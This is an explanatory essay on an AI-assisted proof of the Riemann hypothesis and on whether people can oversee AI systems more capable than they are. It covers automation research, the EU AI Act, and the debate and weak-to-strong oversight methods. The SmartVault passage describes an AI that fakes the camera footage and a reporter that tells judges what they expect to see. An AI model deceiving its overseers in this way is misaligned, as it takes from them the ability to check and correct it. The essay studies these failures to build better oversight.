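Two other projects suggest that the proof is less out of reach than its line count implies. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and people study it. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the Lean version Claude wrote in August came to 13 million lines, because the code also had to include a great deal of earlier mathematics that Wiles could cite. The start-up Axiom Math has turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages,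 into about 16 million lines, or some 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, a crude estimate puts the Riemann code at about 8,300 pages, which a group of specialists could get through. Alpöge calls the code "full of garbage" and expects most of it to turn out unnecessary. Gödel's speed-up theorem guarantees that some theorems have no short proof in a given system, but nobody has shown that the Riemann result is one of them.

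### Who found it?

Nearly everything known about who did what comes from Alpöge's note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge says he chose the approach, which was to adapt an argument Sergei Stepanov published in 1969.

Stepanov was working on a simpler cousin of the hypothesis, where the task comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. Say there are *N* of them. He built a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero *m* times over at every solution, in the way that (*x* − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so *mN* is at most *D*, and

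$$N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

The more repeated zeros he could force, the tighter the limit became. Mathematicians check for repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but the argument fails at this step for ordinary primes because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge got round this with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each link standing in for one repeat. He says he used a toy problem to guide Claude to the right setting. Claude then proposed using √*X* links for a sum over primes and their powers up to *X*, or a thousand links when *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

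IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, the family of symmetrical functions that much of the argument depends on. He added in a footnote that his description of Claude's parts came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. So even the outline of the chain may need correcting.

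Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had played a central role and compared him and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Claude's failure in August seems to support this, since it shows that asking for a proof had not been enough. But by November OpenAI had published the result from which Alpöge's timeline starts. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* also points out that he did not say which version of Claude he used, and a newer model might have needed less guidance. Alpöge also works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. The only way to find out how much he mattered would be to give the same model the same starting point without him.

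### Proofs that people had accepted without reading

Mathematicians have faced something like this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They imagined the smallest possible map that needs five colours and listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which such a map would have to contain. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that any five-colour map with one of these arrangements could be shrunk to a smaller map that still needs five, so the smallest such map cannot exist. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because nobody could check all the cases by hand. But humans had devised the plan, and anyone could follow it. In the Riemann proof, Claude supplied part of the plan as well.

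The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, shows how poorly people check very long proofs. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. After four years of work, twelve referees were only 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then organised a formal check by computer, which confirmed the proof in 2014 and showed that machines are an improvement on people when the only goal is verification.

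Buzzard claimed in a talk described in Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* that nobody, alive or dead, knows every detail of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that mathematicians accept it because senior people say it is fine. If he is right, it would be unfair to demand that any one person understand every line of the Riemann proof. But someone puzzled by a step in Wiles's proof can usually find a colleague who knows that part. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, there was apparently no such colleague for the parts that Claude worked out.

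### What Thurston thought proofs were for

In his classic essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do it. He thought the quarrel over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

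By that standard, the Riemann code had achieved very little by late November. Terence Tao of UCLA had told Dwarkesh Patel in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between old kinds. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him and predicts that mathematicians will spend months searching the proof for insights. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, said that a proof that was both correct and understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of the subject. Any new connection must be somewhere in the 17 million lines, and people have to find it.

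Some mathematicians had started trying to understand the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and shared a draft explanation within two days of the release. Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, though he also says some theorems from his student days took him almost ten years to write up. He thinks a proof of the hypothesis should ultimately be simple, and that the very hard parts are a sign that mathematicians still lack the right definitions. If he is right, mathematicians could use the code to look for those definitions.

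Thurston's essay also contains a warning that rapid progress may drive people out of a field. Early in his career he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, that within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising one another to stay away because he was cleaning it out. He did not believe the field was exhausted, and plenty of good questions remained. But he had supplied answers faster than ways of thinking about them, and newcomers found it hard to get in. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining and building tools that others could use, and that field grew.

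A company that releases hundreds of manuscripts in a day could drive mathematicians out of many fields in the same way. Thurston could see what was happening to his colleagues and change how he worked. An AI company could also change, by publishing fewer results with better explanations, but it would have to care more about whether mathematicians can take part than about how many problems its model has solved.

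### What was left for the mathematicians

Comprehension suffered most, though some of it survived. Most number theorists could not say why the theorem was true, but they knew exactly what it said, which other theorems now followed from it, and why they could rely on it. They could use it on purpose, which a spectator cannot do.

It is harder to judge who contributed. Alpöge did, if his account is right. The profession certainly did, since Claude would have had nothing to combine without Stepanov's argument, the theory of automorphic forms and Mathlib. But most of that work was finished before 2026, and it does not show that the next proof will need anyone new.

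Officially, mathematicians still decide what counts as solved. As of 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, listed the hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute can withhold the prize indefinitely, but a mathematician who wanted to reject the theorem would have to find a fault in the statement or in every one of the checkers. This is as it should be, because mathematicians have never been free to reject a sound proof.

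Mathematicians have more real authority over which problems they work on and when they announce their results, but part of that authority had moved to the AI companies. Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce the proof, because the company was about to make news with its stock market debut, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. His complaint has some force, because Alpöge left most of the explaining to others. But withholding the proof would hardly have been kinder, since other mathematicians would have kept trying to prove something that a colleague already had.

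One of those others was Alessandro Masullo, Conrad's former doctoral student and now an independent mathematician in Rome, who had spent almost 12 years on a completely different approach. He used no AI, partly because he did not trust a model to credit him for his ideas. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, he released his unfinished draft of more than 900 pages. Conrad considered it credible, but Masullo said it was in no state to submit. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which quotes a press report, he said its many imperfections showed that "a human being has been working through it all along".

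## Does overseeing a machine require understanding it?

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without understanding it because they had an exact statement of what it should prove and programs that could check every step. Someone who asks a machine to run a power grid or redesign a pension system has neither. People would have to judge the machine's conduct in some other way, and a short argument suggests that they could not:

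1. To oversee a system, people must be able to tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct.
2. To tell these apart, people must understand the system.
3. People will not understand systems that are sufficiently superior to them.
4. So people cannot oversee such systems.

The conclusion follows only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises that use it. People probably won't be able to follow all the reasoning of a far superior machine, but they may not need to in order to judge what it does.

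### Saying no to everything unfamiliar

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but the judgment it requires can be very crude. A parent who cannot tell a poisonous mushroom from an edible one can keep a child safe by forbidding all wild mushrooms. People could likewise forbid a machine from taking any action they did not recognise, and they would lose only the benefits of the harmless actions they had banned.

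This works only where refusing is safe. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that if shutting down an industrial process is simple and cheap, the controls can do it automatically at the first sign of trouble, but an aircraft in the air cannot just stop. The more people depend on a machine, the harder it is to stop it safely. If a machine ran a city's hospitals, an overseer who switched it off because its behavior looked strange might do more harm than the machine would have.

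### What a patient can judge

A person might understand some of the following without the others: a system's output, the reasoning behind it, the system's aims, and the consequences of acting on the output. For example, a patient knows that her surgeon recommends a new hip but cannot follow his reasons for preferring one implant to another. She may know little about his aims, including whether he earns more by operating. But a year later she knows whether she can climb the stairs without pain, and surgical training would not make her a better judge of that.

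A hip replacement is a favourable case because the patient can judge the result well. She feels it within months and remembers what the old hip was like, and the surgeon can't make her think she is climbing stairs when she isn't.

Other operations are harder to judge. After surgery to remove a tumour, a patient may feel equally well for years whether or not the surgeon removed all of it. Even survival is weak evidence of a surgeon's skill. If a good surgeon loses 2 per cent of his patients and a poor one loses 4 per cent, nearly everyone survives either way, so a patient learns little about her surgeon from surviving. People who know no surgery can compare the two surgeons by counting deaths, but only over many similar operations. A hospital would need records of more than 1,100 by each surgeon to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

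Overseeing a machine by its results works even less well for many of the decisions people might want a superintelligence to help with. If a machine recommends a new way to run an economy, the effects may take decades to appear, and there is no second economy for comparison. People who discover the mistake may be unable to undo it, like Wiener's factory owner, who could judge the results of his programming only once he was bankrupt.

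Knowing the machine's aims would help in these cases, because people could then trust it before seeing the results. But people learn about aims mostly from behavior, and different aims can produce the same good behavior. An employee who wants to do the job well and one who wants a promotion may behave alike until the second is promoted.

The second premise is therefore false as a general claim. It is more plausible for decisions whose results come late, come only once or are easy to fake, which include many of the important ones.

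### Trusting experts without understanding them

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can rationally believe experts even when they have no evidence of their own and could not understand the experts' evidence if they saw it. Hardwig had never mastered first-year calculus, for example, so he might never be able to get the evidence for his belief that relativity is correct. He still thought the belief was rational, because he had good reasons to think physicists had good reasons for it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each person could check a smaller share of that knowledge.

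Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors that measured short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

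Hardwig makes a good case for believing experts. He argues that a rational layman should normally defer to them even when his own objection still seems good to him, because only experts can tell whether the objection matters. Someone who followed this advice with a machine would believe many true things, but he would not be overseeing it, because his judgment would never change what it did. A patient who defers to her doctor's opinion avoids this problem because she still decides whether to have the operation.

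Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, extended this kind of trust to computers, asking how scientists can believe the results of simulations that are epistemically opaque to them. Their answer, "computational reliabilism", is that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso from an unreliable machine is just luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next one will probably be good too.

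Scientists do not have to follow every step inside the simulation, but they do need reasons for calling it reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Scientists check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** They see whether models built in different ways give the same result.
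- **History.** They look at where the techniques have succeeded and failed before.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the assumptions and say what range of results would be believable.

Researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other followed whole local populations connected by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but it reached 5 to 10 per cent more of the population in the second. The comparison gave scientists more reason to trust the predicted timing than the predicted size, and nobody had to trace the individual calculations to learn this.

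This is a good answer to anyone who thinks oversight requires following a machine's reasoning. But people still have to understand something else, such as the equations, the measurements or the disease. Expert knowledge would also be a poor guide to a superintelligence, whose most valuable results would often fall outside what experts had thought believable. Durán and Formanek themselves rank expert knowledge as a rather weak source in most cases.

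### What a good record leaves out

Durán and Formanek admit that a method that has worked well in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one. Even in familiar conditions, a clean record proves less than people tend to think. If a machine makes 1,000 decisions without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At a million decisions a day, that would mean about 3,000 serious failures.

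The calculation is also reliable only if future decisions resemble past ones. When people give a machine more power, they put it in a new situation. In particular, nobody has a record of how it behaves once people cannot stop it, and there is no safe way to collect one.

A person without a useful record can ask someone who knows better. But Hardwig points out that a layman can check on an expert only by asking other experts, so he ends up depending on more of them. Hardwig also thinks bias and dishonesty matter less among experts, because colleagues can test a dishonest expert's arguments and will find him out. This checking by colleagues is a large part of why it is sensible to trust surgeons.

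A superintelligence would have no human colleagues able to check its work. Other machines might check it instead, and some proposed methods rely on this, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. But if the machines had similar training, their judgments might not be independent enough for their agreement to count for much.

The checking has to stop at some point. Hardwig holds that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Durán and Formanek require scientists to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge a simulation reliable, but concede that they cannot say where the chain of such methods ends. With human experts, the chain ends with people whom others can question, but with a superintelligence it might end with a machine that people would have to trust without an independent check.

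### The diamond in the vault

A good record can also mislead people when the system has learned to satisfy its judges. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system runs it.

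The system includes a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. The system searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. The owner does not have to understand the actions, because she only has to look at the picture and see whether the diamond is there, much as the patient only has to climb the stairs.

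Unlike the patient, the owner can be fooled by a false result. The system can produce footage of a safe diamond by stopping the thief, but also by tampering with the camera or putting a fake diamond on the pedestal. The footage looks the same, so people give it the same rating. This can happen without malice, because the system was only searching for footage that people would like. More cameras would help for a while, but a good enough planner could get round those as well. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

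The predictor must in some sense contain the missing fact, because it could not forecast the false footage correctly without accounting for the tampering. The obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the system, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People would train it on simple cases where they were sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered truthfully in complicated ones.

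Two different reporters would get full marks in this training. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. When people can see what happened, both give the same answer. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator scores better because it repeats their mistake.

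Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training. In one, a person operates the vault herself, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels each case with what she really did. Suppose she could exploit any of a hundred software flaws, and an observer thinks to check for only three. If she uses one of the others, he will miss it, and a reporter that imitates him will give an answer that doesn't match her label. But a reporter that imitates someone who checks for all hundred would pass this training, and could still miss tampering that no human would think of.

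The SmartVault is imaginary, and its inventors deliberately look for the worst case, so they do not show that training would usually produce a human simulator. But they do show that people cannot tell which kind of reporter they have from the high marks human judges give it. The Alignment Research Center returned to the vault in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looking for a way to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays from those in which it only seems to. EleutherAI acknowledges in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, its page about a later project on the same problem, that nobody has a sure way to recover what a system knows that people do not.

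However, the example also counts against the second premise. The question "Is the diamond still there?" is easy to understand, and an owner who got a truthful "no" could reject the plan without knowing how the theft worked or how the system reasoned. People can oversee a machine in this way without understanding it, as long as they get honest answers to questions they do understand.

### Ants giving orders

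Honest answers help only if people can understand them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be hard to instruct, because it would have options that people could never have imagined and that would not fit their concepts. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes those humans' fictional memoirs.

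In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters that threaten an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants to have more to spear. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants would think this worse than having no humans at all. But they cannot grasp the idea of an anteater farm, so they could not have forbidden it, and it would not help if the humans told them the truth about it.

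The other memoirs describe humans under tighter rules, with mostly bad results. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infectious disease, so a fungus wipes out colonies. Humans who may only do things the ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from the others but may not develop a drug against the fungus, because a drug would be unfamiliar to the ants.

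In the last memoir, the humans may do whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and the ants no longer have a say. A council of humans decides that the ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council members disagree about this, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that understood relativity would be very different creatures.

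Unlike ants, people can ask questions. A landowner who wrote his will in 1750 could not have left instructions about selling his descendants' genetic data, but a visitor from today could explain the issue to him in an afternoon, and he would probably have a firm opinion. If Deutsch is right, all of a superintelligence's options can be explained to people in this way, although some explanations would take much longer.

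Conitzer says machines may not get so far ahead that people can't usefully weigh in after a lot of effort, but he doubts that anyone can be confident of this. He cites quantum physics as a sign that human comprehension has limits, since people still have no good intuitive grasp of it after a century. But engineers use quantum physics to design lasers, and people who know none of it can decide whether they want a laser pointed at their eyes.

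An overseer mainly needs to know how an option would affect the things she cares about, which is usually much easier than knowing how the option works. The third premise is therefore likely to be true of a superintelligence's reasoning, but it is much less certain to be true of the consequences of its actions. People could not oversee any consequences that did not fit human concepts, even if the machine were honest and obedient, and nobody can say how common such consequences would be.

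### How supervisors lose the skill they need

People can also lose the ability to supervise a machine that is no smarter than they are. In the plants Bainbridge wrote about, engineers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. She argued that this arrangement gradually makes operators unfit for both tasks.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine run the process may be inexperienced again by the time he takes over. He also takes over when something unusual has happened, so he needs more skill than normal.

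The operator's knowledge suffers as well, because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Even a knowledgeable operator needs time to find out what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency doesn't allow time for that.

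Watching a machine is also difficult. Studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic controls may also hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

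Bainbridge thought there was a more serious problem. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is making them well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot keep up with the computer, so he can at most judge whether its decisions look broadly acceptable. But if his judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

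That is a little too strong, because people can often recognise a good result they could not have produced, as the hip patient does. But the operator has to judge a decision before its results are in, and Bainbridge's point holds in that case. She noted that he could follow the computer only if it used methods he understood and worked at a speed he could keep up with, even when better options were available. This would reduce performance, as it does with Wiener's machines that wait for people.

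She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or at least practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. A company looking for savings is likely to spend less on training them. Researchers have since measured how much skill people in other professions lose when machines do the work.

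The third premise of the argument about superintelligence could therefore come true much earlier than expected. If a system works well enough for long enough, people can stop practising and so stop understanding it, even if it is not far superior to them.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to monitor the system's operation. The original proposal, as quoted in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), called for overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Dropping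 "fully" was sensible, since even the developers of a large AI system keep learning new things about what it can do.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The article mentions tools for interpreting the output but does not require overseers to follow the system's reasoning or know its aims. European lawmakers have in effect rejected the strict version of the second premise and settled for overseers knowing what a system is good at, where it fails and how to turn it off.

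This is a reasonable standard for software that sorts job applications, because people know what a good decision would look like and can compare the software's record with it. It would be much less useful for a superintelligence, whose limitations people might discover only by encountering them. The article also requires a way to stop the system "in a safe state", which is difficult if people depend on it as passengers depend on an aircraft in flight.

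Even for ordinary systems, it is hard to say when oversight is good enough. Providers have to make understanding possible, but an overseer who could understand a system may still approve whatever it recommends. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines what standards would show that oversight is effective. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second person may catch a careless mistake by the first, but is less likely to help if both trust the machine.

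Companies can follow Article 14 voluntarily, but regulators cannot enforce it yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

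## Can people check the work of a machine more capable than they are?

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to reject a system's output when it is wrong. Bainbridge thought a person could not do this properly if the computer made better decisions than they did, but checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but even someone who is bad at sudoku can check a finished one in a minute or two by making sure every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9.

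In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a correct "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Deciding whether a large sudoku has a solution is in NP, because the filled-in grid is the evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, so a machine might need a lot of computation to find an answer that people could easily check.

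Checking an example only works for claims that something exists. If a machine reports that a sudoku has no solution, there is no completed grid to check. A programmer can confirm that a program has a particular bug by running it, but cannot confirm in the same way that it has no bugs. Claims that something is the best have the same problem, because they mean that nothing better exists. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaZero, which only a player of roughly the same strength could judge. Many questions for a superintelligence would be of this kind, such as whether a pension system has any serious hidden flaws.

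### Setting two machines against each other

A beginner cannot judge AlphaZero's move, but a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to it, and the two can play on until the game ends. The beginner then only has to count the score. Irving and colleagues proposed doing the same with arguments, in a method they called debate:

1. Two systems of about equal ability see a question, and each gives an answer.
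2. They take turns making short statements, each attacking the weakest point in the other's case.
3. They stop when they reach a limit or when one side has nothing left to add.
4. A human judge decides which system said the most that was true and useful.
5. In training, one system's gain is the other's loss, so both learn to make the arguments that win.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether the passport would arrive in time, rather than compare every destination in the world. She can assume that the second system would have named any place obviously better than Alaska.

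The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as a question for experiments, and ran a small one. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and a third had to identify it from six pixels. The third program was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when an honest program and a lying one each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. Unlike people arguing in words, who can fake a great deal, the programs could not fake the pixels.

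Even if debate worked, people would not check most of what a machine did. The debates take place in training, and afterwards the system can answer without one. Human time is also expensive, so the proposal has other models learn to predict people's verdicts and judge most of the training debates. People would judge only a sample, and much would depend on how well these models generalised from it.

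### What perfect debaters could settle

There is a mathematical reason to hope that a weak judge can supervise much stronger debaters. Suppose the judge follows a fixed procedure *H* that takes polynomial time and ends in a yes or a no. If a single system offers evidence *x* on a question *q*, the judge can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x \; H(q, x),$$

meaning that some *x* makes the judge say yes. These are the problems in NP. If a second system may reply with *y*, the form becomes

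$$\exists x \; \forall y \; H(q, x, y),$$

meaning that the first system can say something that convinces the judge whatever the second one replies. Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that, for every reply". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

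The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies her procedure without mistakes or prejudice. It also assumes that the procedure captures what people want to know. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that even a sketch of a safety case for debate needs further assumptions, including that training converges and that the systems explore enough of the possible arguments.

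### From 17 million lines to one

Debate can be short because a lie about something large usually requires a lie about one of its parts. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million. If one system claims there are 78,500, its rival can ask how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, which don't add up to 78,500, so the first system has to give a false count for at least one half. The rival points out which one, and they divide that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge only has to check the addition and test that number.

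The disputed part of a long argument can shrink in the same way. Imagine an argument in ordinary language that is as long as the code of the Riemann proof, about 17 million lines. Lean can check the code, but no program can check the argument. The system defending the argument states what it has established by the midpoint, and the critic says which half contains the first mistake. This leaves 8.5 million lines. About 16,600 lines remain after 10 rounds, about 16 after 20, and one after 24.

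Even if the judge doesn't understand the words in that line, she might still be able to rule on it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute in which both sides agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One side denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that the denial is wrong. They expected this example to make readers uneasy, and it should, because the judge knows which side won but almost nothing about the proof. She took the three agreed statements on trust, and if the two systems cooperated to deceive her, she could not tell.

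Some good arguments also do not depend on a single line. A historian may conclude from the ink, spelling, handwriting and a wrong date that a letter is forged, though none of these would be enough on its own. The debaters could argue about how much each clue should count, but it is unclear whether that gives the right answer when the clues interact.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a more serious difficulty after experiments in which people debated simple but counterintuitive physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how the debater with the wrong answer could make a long, complicated argument that the other side could not answer briefly. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was false, and so that some step in the argument was wrong, without being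 able to say which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose the chain has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and each looks 99 per cent likely to be correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is about 37 per cent. But the rules require the honest debater to attack one step. Whichever she picks will probably be sound, in which case she loses even though she was right to doubt the argument as a whole. The original theory avoided this problem because it assumed perfect debaters, who can always find the faulty step.

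Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest side that does exponentially more. But the system making a claim has to write out its whole case in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, the system would have to explain in advance why every piece of the code works.

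*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep debates short. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability of each smaller claim without looking for the flaw. The prover must then argue that one of these estimates is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99 per cent, which over many steps would make the whole argument improbable. If the prover did not know where the flaw was either, it could not show that any of the estimates was unreasonable. The burden of finding the flaw therefore falls on the prover, which made the argument complicated.

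They prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also always win, but only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. Some true conclusions may have no stable argument that a machine can find, and the method would reject them. Rejecting a true conclusion is safer than accepting a false one, and it may matter little for claims about a computer program, because the prover can run many tests that together make a good case even if no single test does. It could matter more in mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof. An earlier preprint stated the theorem with a wrong definition of stability. According to the July 2026 version, three of its authors found and fixed the error.

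### Splitting the question, and learning from a weaker teacher

In recursive assistance, also known as amplification, a person splits a question that is too hard for her into easier ones. Someone who can't tell whether a city should build a flood barrier might ask how far the sea will rise, what a flood would cost and how often barriers fail. An AI system answers these, splitting them further if necessary, and she combines the answers. The system then trains on her answer until it can give such answers directly, which lets it help with still harder questions.

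In theory this can handle the same class of problems as debate, but Irving and colleagues note that it relies on people to ask the right questions. Conitzer's ants, for example, would never have asked whether anyone was farming anteaters. In a debate, the rival system has a reason to raise whatever the person has not thought of.

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable teacher labels examples without dividing the question into parts, and gets some of them wrong. A more capable student then trains on those labels. Researchers hope the student will learn what the labels were meant to teach without also learning the mistakes. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains that the weak teacher model stands in for people supervising systems beyond their own abilities.

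*Trust Functions* (2026) used the weak teacher's internal states to predict which of its labels were right, and trained the student only on labels that seemed trustworthy. In world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the student did as well as one trained on the true answers, and sometimes better. But the method does not transfer directly to human teachers, because nobody can record the state of a person's brain in that way and tell which of her judgments to trust. People's mistakes may also follow a pattern, which a strong student could learn and reproduce, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

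### What happened when people judged debates

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as one would expect if the truth is easier to defend. However, the debaters' main advantage was having read the story. A superintelligence would also think better than its judge, and that advantage is harder to imitate in an experiment.

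Two later experiments with human judges compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom shared mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of them. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, then questioned either two debaters or one adviser over three rounds, and decided again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

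*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, that few participants knew much about. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and they had three turns of at most 100 words.

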